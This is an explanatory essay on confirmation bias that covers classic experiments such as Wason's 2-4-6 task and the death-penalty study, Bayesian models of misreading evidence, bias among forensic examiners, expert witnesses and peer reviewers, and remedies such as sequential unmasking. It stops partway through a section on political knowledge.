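# Confirmation bias among experts and executives, and the mistake of reading silence as agreement

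## What confirmation bias is

Confirmation bias, sometimes called myside bias, is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists have mostly studied it in individuals. In a company, laboratory or government office, there is the further problem that the people who could correct a leader's belief often say nothing.

Confirmation bias is a separate mistake from reading silence as agreement, and a person working alone can make it. In an invented example, a chief executive presents a launch plan to nine managers, asks whether anyone sees a problem, hears nothing for a few seconds and concludes that everybody agrees. That conclusion is wrong if even one manager doubts the plan but has a reason to keep quiet. The executive's mistake is to overlook that a doubter would have been as quiet as a supporter. The plan itself may also be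 bad because of earlier confirmation bias, in which the people who drew it up gave too much credit to the evidence in its favour despite their experience.

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the field, describes the usual sense of the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to an existing belief, expectation or hypothesis. Wider definitions also include memory. A manager who believes in a supplier may call only its satisfied customers (biased search), blame its late delivery on bad luck but a rival's on bad management (biased interpretation), and a year later recall mainly the deliveries that came on time (biased recall). Distinguishing these forms is useful because correcting one may not correct another. A complete file of customer reports corrects the search, but the manager may still misread the reports.

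The evidence is also uneven, and it is weakest for recall. *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?* pooled experiments on whether people better remember information that supports their views, and found the effect only inconsistently. In the researchers' own experiments, people often read unwelcome material closely and remembered it fairly well, while disliking it and remaining unpersuaded. Much more evidence supports bias in search and interpretation, though later work has scaled back the original claims about both.

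### The 2-4-6 task

The best-known experiment on how people search for evidence is a number puzzle. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that the numbers fit a simple rule he had in mind. The students wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and after each one Wason told them whether it fit the rule. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident that they had found it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

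One first-year student, aged 19, for example, tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. All four conformed to the rule, and she announced that one adds two each time. Wason told her that this was wrong. She tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, which also conformed, and announced that the middle number is the mean of the other two, which was also wrong. Her third and fourth rules were much the same idea in other words. She then tried 1, 4, 9, her first triple without equal spacing. It conformed, and her fifth announcement, after 17 minutes, was correct.

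Six of the 29 students announced the right rule on their first attempt. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. Before announcing a rule, the six had tried eight triples on average, compared with fewer than four for the students who began with a wrong rule. About a fifth of the six students' triples had received a "no", compared with 4% for the others. More than half the time, students who had just learned that a rule was wrong wrote down another triple that fitted it. Wason considered whether the students had expected only one right answer, as in the number series of intelligence tests. He replied that the wrong first answers mattered less than the strategy behind them, which tended to keep students from finding the right answer.

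Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, disputed the diagnosis. They said the students were using a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis on cases where it predicts a "yes". Such a test can disprove a hypothesis. If Wason's rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the triple 1, 3, 5 would have received a "no" and disproved "add two". The strategy fails on the 2-4-6 task because every triple that rises by two also fits the true rule, which is that the numbers rise, so testing such triples can't produce a "no". Wason designed the task to have this property.

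The same problem occurs outside the laboratory. Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to advertise a product, when any visual medium would do. Each commercial succeeds, so the manufacturer keeps using television and never learns that magazine advertisements would work too.

The strategy works well for a rare disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in a population of 10,000 have the disease, and that a doctor's hypothesis about risk factors also picks out 100 people, 60 of whom are ill. If the doctor examines people the hypothesis picks out (a positive test), 40 in every 100 will be healthy, and each of them reveals an error in the hypothesis. If the doctor examines the other 9,900 (a negative test), only 40 of them, about one in 250, will have the disease. A positive test is therefore 99 times as likely to reveal an error.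 Klayman and Ha show that when a hypothesis covers about as many cases as the property it is meant to predict, the chance that a positive test reveals an error, divided by the chance that a negative test does, is (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of all cases that have the property. So positive tests are more likely to reveal errors whenever p is below one half, and Klayman and Ha argue that most real hypotheses are about properties rarer than that.

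The consequences of error can still favor the opposite choice. When an infection is dangerous, missing a case is worse than treating someone needlessly, so it is better to examine the people who are uninfected according to the hypothesis.

So looking where a "yes" is likely is not in itself a sign of bias, as long as the test could have come out badly for the idea. Klayman and Ha also report a 1980 variation on Wason's task by Tweney and colleagues. Instead of answering "yes" or "no", the experimenters called each triple DAX if it was ascending and MED if it was not. People then made even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the puzzle far more often, because they now had two rules to find and ran positive tests on both. Naming the alternative probably helped them more than a resolve to be self-critical would have.

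### Choosing what to read

People don't have much at stake in a triple of numbers. To study how people search for information about views they care about, researchers usually give them a choice of what to read. A participant first states an attitude or makes a decision, for example on abortion or on the guilt of a defendant in a mock trial. The experimenter then offers a list of article titles or abstracts, typically half supporting the participant's side and half opposing it, and records which ones the participant picks.

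Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, statistically pooled the results of studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. They found a moderate preference for information that supports one's existing views (d = 0.36, where d is the difference in standard deviations). *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, a later paper that counts 91 studies in the pool, converts that figure into a ratio of 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one. Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the opposing side close to one time in three.

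This preference is real but far from absolute, and it varied with circumstances. It was weaker when the view had little to do with participants' values, when they held it without conviction, and when the available material was of poor quality. It was also weaker among people who were confident in their view, perhaps because they did not expect opposing articles to hurt. The preference reversed when the opposing material was useful. For instance, people who expected to take part in a debate chose more of their opponents' arguments, since they would have to answer them. Hart and colleagues explain the pattern as a conflict between wanting to defend one's views and wanting to be accurate. The debate result suggests that a person's task can change the balance without any change in the person.

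Experiments offer people equal amounts of information that supports and contradicts their views, but daily life seldom does. An early review by Freedman and Sears in 1965 found little experimental evidence that people prefer supporting information, but pointed out that it predominates in most people's surroundings anyway. Someone without this preference can therefore still end up reading mostly material they agree with.

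### The death-penalty study

People can also judge the same evidence differently. The standard demonstration is an experiment published in 1979 by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and selected 48 with firm, consistent views, 24 in favour and 24 opposed. Each student read about two fabricated studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates across states and the other compared them over time, and the experimenters varied which method went with which result. For each study, students first saw the bare result, then a description of the method and criticisms of it. They rated the study and any change in their own views on scales from −8 to +8.

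In the original ratings, reported by Guess and Coppock (2020), supporters of capital punishment gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 for how well the researchers had conducted it and the anti-deterrence study −1.6. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. Each side also rated the study that supported its view as more convincing, by 3.2 points among supporters and 2.2 among opponents. Psychologists use the term "biased assimilation" for judging evidence as stronger when it agrees with one's own view.

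After reading only a study's result, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported that their attitudes had shifted in the direction of that result. The two camps diverged only after reading the methods and criticisms, which gave both something to object to. At that stage, supporters reported that even the anti-deterrence study had left them 0.7 of a point more in favour of the death penalty. Over both studies together, supporters reported moving 1.5 points towards the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points away from it. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, later observed the process more directly. People spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result.

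Lord and his colleagues concluded that mixed evidence drives opposing camps further apart, but this conclusion has not held up well. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and got nearly the same ratings, with gaps of 3.2 and 2.8 points in judged quality. The camps also reported moving apart, as they had in the original study. But the original design had no control condition, since every student saw the same mixture of evidence. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for and against, both camps moved in the direction of the evidence they received. They add that no replication has found polarisation when it measured attitudes before and after, rather than asking people how far they had moved. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, were slightly less dismissive and called polarisation real but infrequent.

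People do rate unwelcome studies lower, but they usually still learn something from them. The 1979 experiment alone does not justify accusing one's opponents of being immune to evidence.

### A model of misreading

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, built an economic model of how much misreading evidence can distort a belief when the rest of the reasoning is sound. An agent considers two hypotheses, A and B, and starts with even odds. Signals arrive one at a time, and each points to the true hypothesis with probability t. Once the agent leans towards one hypothesis, there is a probability q that it misreads a signal against that hypothesis as support. It always reads supporting signals correctly. The agent doesn't know that it misreads signals, and it updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

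Suppose, for illustration, that t is 0.7, q is 0.5, and the agent perceives five signals in a row for A. The weight of a signal is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the agent, each signal has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Five of them give odds of (7/3)^5, or about 69 to 1, so the agent is 98.6% sure of A.

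An observer who knows about the misreading gives the first signal its full weight of 7/3, because the agent had no leaning when it came. After that, the agent perceives support for A either by reading an A signal correctly or by misreading a B signal. This happens with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if A is true, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if B is true. Each of the four later signals therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.85/0.65, about 1.3, and the odds come to (7/3) × (0.85/0.65)^4, about 6.8 to 1, or 87%. The agent puts the chance of error at one in seventy, when it is about one in eight.

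A contrary signal that does get through keeps its full weight, since the agent never misreads in that direction. With mixed evidence this leads to stranger results, as the same arithmetic shows:

| Signals as the agent perceives them, in order | Agent's belief | Observer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, A | 98.6% for A | 87% for A |
| A, A, A, B, B | 70% for A | 42% for A |
| A, A, B, B, B | 70% for B | 81% for B |

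In the middle row, the agent favours A, while the observer, using the agent's own perceptions, thinks B is more likely. In the bottom row, the agent has only just come to favour B and is not confident enough in it, probably because the agent misread some of the earlier evidence for B.

More evidence may not correct the error. Suppose that B is true but the agent has come to lean towards A. The agent then perceives support for A 65% of the time, so the mistaken belief tends to grow. Modeling the signals as a random walk, with t and q as before, gives about a 19% chance that the agent ends up permanently and increasingly convinced of the wrong hypothesis. An agent who read every signal correctly would eventually settle on the truth. With t at 0.7, permanent error is possible only when q is above about 0.29; below that value, the biased agent also learns the truth eventually.

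The model's logic is useful, although real people don't have a fixed q and presumably misread some signals more than others. Experiments by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues on how people choose and pay financial advisers offer some support for the mechanism. Their results are in line with models in which unclear signals reinforce current beliefs. *First Impression Bias* (2020) documents that early impressions also influence professionals, in this case financial analysts.

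### Overconfidence, motive and reasonable doubt

The bottom row of the table shows how confirmation bias differs from overconfidence. Confirmation bias is a way of handling evidence, whereas overconfidence means being surer than the evidence warrants. Rabin and Schrag find that confirmation bias leads to overconfidence on average, because most people have held their current belief for most of the time they were gathering evidence. Someone who has recently changed their mind can be underconfident instead. Overconfidence can also arise without any favouritism towards a belief, as when someone thinks an instrument is more accurate than it is.

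Motivated reasoning is harder to separate from confirmation bias. It is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants, whereas confirmation bias needs only a conclusion one already holds. The agent in the model has no wishes, and Wason's students had little reason to care whether the numbers went up by two. The two causes are easiest to tell apart in a person who expects bad news but hopes for good news. A patient who believes that a lump is malignant would look for signs of malignancy if prior belief guided the search, and for reassurance if desire did. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* found that people under a suggested threat to their health chose the more reassuring information, and it tentatively suggests that this may override the wish to defend one's own opinion. An executive with a product to launch usually both expects and wants it to succeed, so an onlooker who sees the executive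 dismiss a warning cannot tell whether belief or desire was the cause. The cause affects the remedy, because better procedures for reading evidence may help with a prior belief but do not remove an incentive such as a bonus that depends on the launch date.

Some resistance to surprising evidence is correct. Attention takes effort, and Rabin and Schrag point out that a sensible person may stop looking once a belief is strong enough. But stopping has a drawback, because early guesses can get in the way of seeing what is there. They describe an experiment by Bruner and Potter in which people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who started with a severe blur ever named the picture correctly, compared with more than half of those who started with a light one, though the final image was equally sharp for all. Still, ignoring evidence against a belief is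 a milder fault than counting it as support.

Someone with good grounds for a belief can reasonably suspect a study that contradicts it, because that study is more likely to contain a mistake than one that agrees. The lopsided ratings in the death-penalty experiment therefore do not by themselves show that the students were irrational. Checking surprising results more closely is also defensible, up to a point, but people who check only those results will miss the mistakes in studies that agree with them.

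We can calculate how far someone may reasonably discount contrary evidence. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure, on good evidence, that a valve is sound, and tests it with a gauge that gives the wrong verdict one time in ten. If the gauge reads "faulty", the odds that the valve is sound fall from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1. The engineer is right to think the gauge has probably erred, but should now be only about 92% sure of the valve. A second independent reading of "faulty" lowers that to 55%, and a third to 12%. A biased engineer blames the gauge each time and goes back to 99%.

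## Confirmation bias in professional judgment

Researchers have looked for confirmation bias in doctors, judges, managers and forensic examiners. They have published a great deal about bias in these professions, but most of it concerns other biases.

Berthet (2022), in *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, reviewed 79 articles on management, finance, medicine and law. He concluded that professionals in all four fields are prone to bias, and that overconfidence is the most recurrent kind. In his summary table, he labels nearly 80 works by the bias they deal with. Only three are labelled "confirmation bias", all of them in law. One is theoretical. In another, college students read a mock police file, and those who formed an early hypothesis about the suspect sought and interpreted later evidence in its favour. The third, the only empirical study of professionals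 among them, found that judges trusted a detained defendant's statements less, and were more likely to convict, when they had ordered the detention themselves than when a colleague had. Some works in the table deal with several biases and may touch on confirmation bias, but it isn't their main subject.

The other fields don't supply the missing evidence. Berthet's material on finance is mostly about private investors, who trade too much and hold on to losing shares. He calls the empirical evidence on managers' strategic decisions quite weak, because the typical paper lists a few biases and illustrates each with a business failure. In one example, the head of the American retailer Montgomery Ward firmly believed that a depression would follow the Second World War, as one had followed the First, so he refused to expand and the company permanently lost market share to Sears.

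He was wrong, but that doesn't show that he misread the evidence he had at the time, and people who know the outcome are poor judges of whether he did. In an experiment that Berthet describes, 37 physicians read eight medical cases and picked out the biases they saw from a list. They found 3.45 biases per case when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis, and 1.75 when it implied a right one. Knowing that an executive failed probably also makes people more likely to see confirmation bias in the executive's decisions.

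*Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 studies covering 6,810 physicians. Every study reported at least one bias or personality trait that affected physicians' decisions. However, the reviewers rated 12 of the 20 as low quality, and 14 used written cases instead of real patients or specimens. Only three studies included confirmation bias, each as one of eight or more biases. One of these put anaesthesiology residents through 38 simulated emergencies and linked a group of biases, including confirmation bias, to errors in half of the emergencies, but the separate contribution of confirmation bias is unknown.

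Two broad reviews of bias in health care don't establish how common confirmation bias is. Featherston, Downie and colleagues (2020), in *Decision making biases in the allied health professions*, reviewed 149 studies, 77% of which found some sign of bias, but the studies covered more than 30 biases, including stereotypes about patients. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, found 16 articles, two of which reported on confirmation bias. One found it in 55.6% of the 2020 cases in which doctors had to move a patient up to intensive care. In those cases the first assessment had proved inadequate, so the figure doesn't show how often the same reasoning led to a correct diagnosis.

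The reviews therefore support the claim that trained people make systematic errors, but they provide little evidence of how often confirmation bias is the cause. Forensic science offers more direct evidence because researchers can give an examiner the same material twice, or give two examiners the same material with different background information.

### Fingerprint examiners and their own past cases

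In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombing to Brandon Mayfield, who was innocent, and other fingerprint experts confirmed the match. Around that time the neuroscientist Itiel Dror wanted to test whether examiners would stand by their own past decisions if they saw the same prints in a different context. He discussed the idea with Dave Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Charlton was certain that they would and urged Dror not to waste his time.

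In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested covertly at some point in the following year. For each one, the researchers retrieved a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each examiner that examiner's pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

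One examiner again called the prints a match. Three now called them a definite non-match, and another said there was too little information to decide.

Five examiners are too few to show how common such reversals are. The 95% confidence interval for the true proportion runs from about 28% to over 99%. The study also had no control group of examiners who looked at their old cases again without the Madrid story, so ordinary inconsistency could explain some of the changes. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners who saw the same prints again reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more reversals among five examiners would occur from inconsistency alone only about once in 2,200 attempts, so the story almost certainly changed some of the decisions.

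Dror and colleagues defend the small sample on similar grounds. They argue that even if they had tested ten times as many examiners and nobody else had changed their mind, about 10% would still have proved susceptible. This is fair, but the 10% applies to a very strong suggestion. If a trusted colleague reports that the FBI made a notorious mistake with these same prints, an examiner has good reason to believe they don't match. The examiners went wrong by presenting this belief as something they had seen in the ridges.

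Dror and Charlton's next experiment was closer to routine police work. Slides from the National Academies describe it as a response to objections that the first sample was too small or the context too unusual. Six experienced examiners each received eight sets of prints, some with ordinary context such as a suspect's confession. They reversed about one in six of the past judgments that came with such context. This is probably a better guide to everyday casework than the first experiment's four in five, although it too comes from a handful of people. Difficulty also matters, since in earlier laboratory work emotional context affected students' judgments of unclear prints but had minimal effect on clear ones.

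### A DNA mixture

DNA evidence has a better reputation than fingerprints, and deserves it when the sample is good and comes from one person. Mixtures of several people's DNA are harder to interpret. The laboratory produces a chart of peaks, each marking a genetic variant in the sample, and the analyst has to decide which faint peaks are real and which could have come from the same person.

In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) used a DNA mixture from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had named other men as part of a plea bargain, and they denied involvement. State law did not allow his testimony without corroboration, so the prosecution depended on the DNA. The original analysts concluded that they could not exclude the suspects. Dror and Hampikian gave the same material to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory,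 who had an average of nearly nine years' experience. They told these analysts nothing about the plea bargain or the testimony. Twelve of the analysts excluded one of the suspects, four found the evidence on him inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original conclusion.

This experiment is good evidence that analysts' judgments of mixtures are subjective. The 17 analysts worked in one laboratory and followed the same guidelines, yet they gave all three possible answers. Dror and Hampikian also cite an exercise in which the statistics that laboratories calculated for the same mixture ranged from one in 434,600 to about one in a quadrillion. Criminal Legal News' *Three's a Crowd* describes a later study that also found large differences between laboratories and between examiners in the same laboratory.

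But the same disagreement weakens the case for bias. If analysts differ this much when they know nothing about a case, the original conclusion may have been unusual and unrelated to the plea bargain. One of the 17 reached the same conclusion without being told about the case. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to tell a random half of the analysts about the testimony and compare the two halves' conclusions. Dror and Hampikian claim only that the context "appears" to have influenced the result, and they acknowledge that real casework makes firm conclusions difficult.

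### Experts hired by one side

In court, experts for the prosecution usually judge an offender to be more dangerous than experts for the defence do. This could be because lawyers choose experts who already agree with them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) removed that possibility by randomly assigning each expert to a side.

Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tools for assessing sex offenders if they agreed to do some paid work a few weeks later. One tool was the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires judgments such as whether a person is superficially charming. The other was the Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending and leaves less to the assessor's discretion. When 108 of the experts returned, a man posing as a lawyer told some that they were working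 for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. He made slightly partisan but realistic remarks and hinted at future work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The experts then scored the same offenders' files for $400.

Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* puts the gap on the PCL-R at about three points in each of the three main cases. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary measurement error would produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. The effect was weaker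 on the Static-99R, where the difference was statistically significant in only one of four cases, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013).

This experiment is strong evidence that an assignment can change how a professional reads a file, but it is less clear that the cause is confirmation bias. The experts had a client, a fee and some hope of further work, so the cause may have been motivated reasoning. They may also have taken an initial view of the offenders from the lawyer and then read the files to fit it, which would be confirmation bias. The experiment can't separate these causes. It also didn't include experts working for a neutral party, so it doesn't show whether the assignment shifted the judgments of one side or both.

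Selection adds to the effect outside the laboratory. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. Those who opposed the death penalty more strongly were more willing to work for the defence and more likely to refuse such cases altogether. A court may therefore hear from experts who leaned towards one side before anyone hired them and then moved further towards it.

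More recent experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with relevant training, more than half of them still students, to assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse. They told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants assigned to the defence put more emphasis on points against the child's statement than those assigned to the alleged victim's lawyer. Otzipka and Volbert also describe earlier experiments by Arbiyah and colleagues, in which letters from opposing parties did not produce any allegiance. Perhaps a letter or an online instruction creates less loyalty than meeting a lawyer and being paid. The size of the effect in Murrie's study does not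 apply to every hired expert.

### Scientists judging other scientists

Scientists bring their own theories to the papers they review for journals, even though they have no client. *Publication Prejudices*, by the psychologist Michael Mahoney (1977), reports an experiment on 75 reviewers for a journal whose contributors mostly believed in using rewards to change behaviour. Mahoney sent them manuscripts on the disputed question of whether rewards undermine people's interest in an activity. All the manuscripts described the same experimental procedure, but some had results that supported the reviewers' presumed view, some had results that contradicted it, some had mixed results and some had none.

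Reviewers were much harsher on the manuscripts with unwelcome results, and they rated the method as worse although it was identical. They also agreed poorly with one another. Mahoney had accidentally left a small error in the manuscripts, and reviewers who disliked the results were more likely to notice it. Their extra scrutiny was therefore at least partly genuine, while the other reviewers tended to miss the error because they were reading less carefully.

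*Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (Emerson et al., 2010) reports a larger test of a related preference. More than 200 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals each received one of two versions of an invented paper, only one of which showed that a treatment had an effect. About 97% of reviewers recommended that version for publication, compared with 80% for the other. Again, reviewers found more errors in the version without an effect and gave its identical methods a lower score. Reviewers can prefer positive findings without holding any prior belief about the treatment, so the study supports Mahoney's result only in part.

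In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler reported two experiments, one with advanced graduate students in the sciences and one with working scientists on both sides of the dispute over parapsychology. In both, participants rated research reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with strong beliefs. It was also larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had assigned subjects to groups properly.

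Koehler then argued that this pattern, like the lopsided ratings in the death-penalty study, may be defensible because a study's result is itself evidence about its quality.

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of studies in a field are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the other 30% are flawed and are right half the time. A scientist who is 90% sure of a theory reads a study that contradicts it. By Bayes' rule, the scientist should lower their estimate of the chance that the study is sound from 70% to 46%. If the study had supported the theory, they should have raised it to 79%. A careful reasoner would therefore judge contradicting studies to be much lower in quality than supporting ones.

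Allowing for the chance that the study is flawed, a contrary result is about 3.5 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. The same reasoner should therefore still lower their confidence in the theory from 90% to 72%.

The scientist risks using the prior belief twice. Someone who marks the study down to 46% because of its result, and then treats 46% as an independent assessment of the method, will give the study too little weight, and confidence will fall only to 81%. If the scientist reads one study on each side, the two should cancel out and leave confidence at 90%. But a scientist who first marks one up and the other down because of the original belief, and then weighs them, ends up about 95% sure. The mixed evidence has strengthened the belief, as participants in the death-penalty study reported of their own beliefs.

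Koehler's defence works for forming an opinion about a study's quality, but not for using that opinion to weigh the same result again. His account fits the difference between general and specific judgments fairly well, because a surprising result gives a reader some reason to suspect a hidden flaw, but much less reason to change their mind about a procedure that the paper describes in full. The defence also requires the prior belief to be well founded. Believers and sceptics in parapsychology can both be consistent when they distrust each other's studies, though at least one side started from a mistaken view.

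Journal reviewers have an additional duty because other people rely on what gets published. If most reviewers in a field share a theory and reject studies that contradict it, readers will mistake the published support for independent confirmation, when much of it reflects the reviewers' original belief. Even when it is reasonable for a reviewer to discount such studies in forming a private opinion, rejecting them for publication can mislead everyone else.

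### Withholding context

The same double counting makes context dangerous in a crime laboratory. Suppose an examiner calls a doubtful print a match because they heard that the suspect confessed. The jury then treats the confession and the match as two separate pieces of evidence, though the match rests partly on the confession. Even if knowing about the confession made the examiner's opinion more likely to be correct, it would make the opinion less useful to the court, which needs to know what the print adds to the other evidence.

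*Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic evaluators, when asked about bias, name willpower and introspection as possible remedies. But the instruction to ignore the context did not protect four of the five fingerprint examiners. More structured thinking hasn't done much better. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants use the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method from intelligence work in which the analyst lists all the possible explanations in a table and checks every piece of evidence against each. The method had no significant effect on ratings or on the choice of evidence. They also report that, in experiments by Sauerland and colleagues, allegiance persisted both when participants were told to consider both sides and when they were given three alternative scenarios. These studies could have missed small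 benefits, but they give little reason to rely on such methods alone.

The alternative is to control what the examiner knows and when. In 2008 the biologist Dan Krane and colleagues proposed "sequential unmasking" for DNA evidence, and in 2015 Dror, Krane and others extended it to other forensic comparisons as "linear sequential unmasking". Krane's summary of the rule is that analysts should reach conclusions about the evidence sample, and write them down, before they look at any reference sample. For the Georgia mixture, it would work roughly as follows:

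1. A case manager reads the file and passes on only what the analyst needs. The plea bargain stays with the manager.
2. The analyst studies the chart from the crime scene alone, and records which peaks are real, how many people probably contributed and which combinations are possible.
3. The analyst receives the victim's profile, whose presence in the sample is no surprise, and works out what remains.
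4. Only then does the analyst see the suspects' profiles and compare them with the record.
5. If the comparison leads the analyst to revise an earlier judgment, the revision and the reason for it go into the record as well.

The order in which a DNA analyst sees the evidence and the suspect's profile matters because the profile shows which reading of a faint peak would include the suspect. An analyst who decided that the peak was noise before seeing the profile can't change that decision unnoticed.

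In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between analysis and comparison*, Ulery and colleagues (2015) had 170 examiners mark the features of a crime-scene print before and after they saw the print to compare it with. In 90% of the cases where examiners declared a match, they had added or removed features after seeing the second print. Many of these changes may have been improvements, since a clear print can help an examiner find real detail in a smudged one. In the study's one false match, however, the examiner had added nearly all the matching features during the comparison. If examiners record their first judgment before seeing the second print, another examiner or a court can see what they changed afterward.

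Medicine provides a more direct test of withholding information. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, gathered 21 trials in which one assessor knew which treatment each patient had received and another did not. On average, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. This result doesn't show how many errors sequential unmasking prevents in forensic work. To measure that, a laboratory would have to assign samples of known origin at random to the ordinary or the sequential procedure, and count both false matches and missed ones. Most of the case for sequential unmasking still rests on evidence that forensic examiners are biased and that blinding works in other fields.

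Withholding irrelevant case details from an analyst mainly requires extra staff and time. Somebody else has to read the file and decide what is relevant, which may be difficult in a laboratory with only two or three people, and the extra records slow the work down. Withholding too much could also do harm, because an examiner may need to know what surface a print came from or how a technician processed a sample. This is the most serious practical objection, and a reason to choose carefully what to withhold. Dror and Hampikian gave their 17 analysts the DNA concentration and the laboratory conditions, and withheld only the story of the crime.

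Some experts also doubt that the procedure is needed at all. *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation* reports that forensic experts are generally reluctant to accept that they need safeguards against bias. Many see bias more readily in their colleagues than in themselves. After Murrie's team sent participants their scores, public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Some examiners may also take the proposal as an accusation of dishonesty or carelessness. Dror and colleagues explicitly reject that reading of their fingerprint results, which they attribute to the ordinary limits of human judgment.

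Blinding has limits even where everyone accepts it. It can't make an ambiguous sample clear; the 17 analysts disagreed even though they had no context. It is also hard to apply when the same person must gather the evidence and judge it, as a doctor does with a patient or an executive with a product. Parts of such work can still be done blind. A radiologist can describe a scan before reading the referring doctor's diagnosis, and a manager can score bids before learning which supplier made them. Some journals now review a study's methods and commit to publishing it before the results exist, so reviewers like Mahoney's can't base their decision on the results.

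## Whether expertise strengthens or weakens the bias

Judges, fingerprint examiners and journal reviewers can all misread evidence, but research is mixed on whether they do so more or less often than people without their training. A popular claim is that they do it more, because clever and knowledgeable people are better at defending what they already believe. Some of the confusion arises because researchers have used "expertise" to mean four different things.

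Domain knowledge is what someone knows about a subject. Intelligence and numeracy (skill with numbers) are general abilities that apply to any subject. Experience is time spent doing the work. Feeling like an expert is a belief about oneself, and it may have little to do with the other three. A cardiologist reading a pension fund's report is probably intelligent and very experienced in medicine, but may be more confident than their knowledge of pensions justifies.

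### Political knowledge

The main evidence that domain knowledge makes people more biased comes from students. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran one experiment with 126 students from introductory political science courses and another with 136. They tested the students' political knowledge with 17 questions, such as what share of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto, and compared the top third with the bottom third.

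In one task, students could open eight of 16 arguments hidden on a screen, all about gun control or affirmative action. Labels showed which group each argument came from, such as the National Rifle Association, and the students knew which side each group was on. The experimenters had asked them to be even-handed, but students in the top third for political knowledge took 70–75% of their arguments from groups they agreed with. Among these students, opponents of gun control opened about six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

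In the other task, the students rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side. Those who knew the most, and those with the strongest views, took 25% to 50% longer to read arguments they disagreed with. When asked for their thoughts, they mostly wrote objections to those arguments. Their attitudes also became more extreme, by an average of 27% among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action. Unlike the death-penalty experiment, this one measured attitudes before and after the task.

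The effect of knowledge was less consistent than this summary suggests. Knowledge significantly affected which arguments students chose to read, on both issues and in both experiments. But when students rated arguments about gun control in the first experiment, the least knowledgeable third were as biased as the most knowledgeable, and in the second experiment the difference was only marginally significant. Each third contained only about 20 students per issue.

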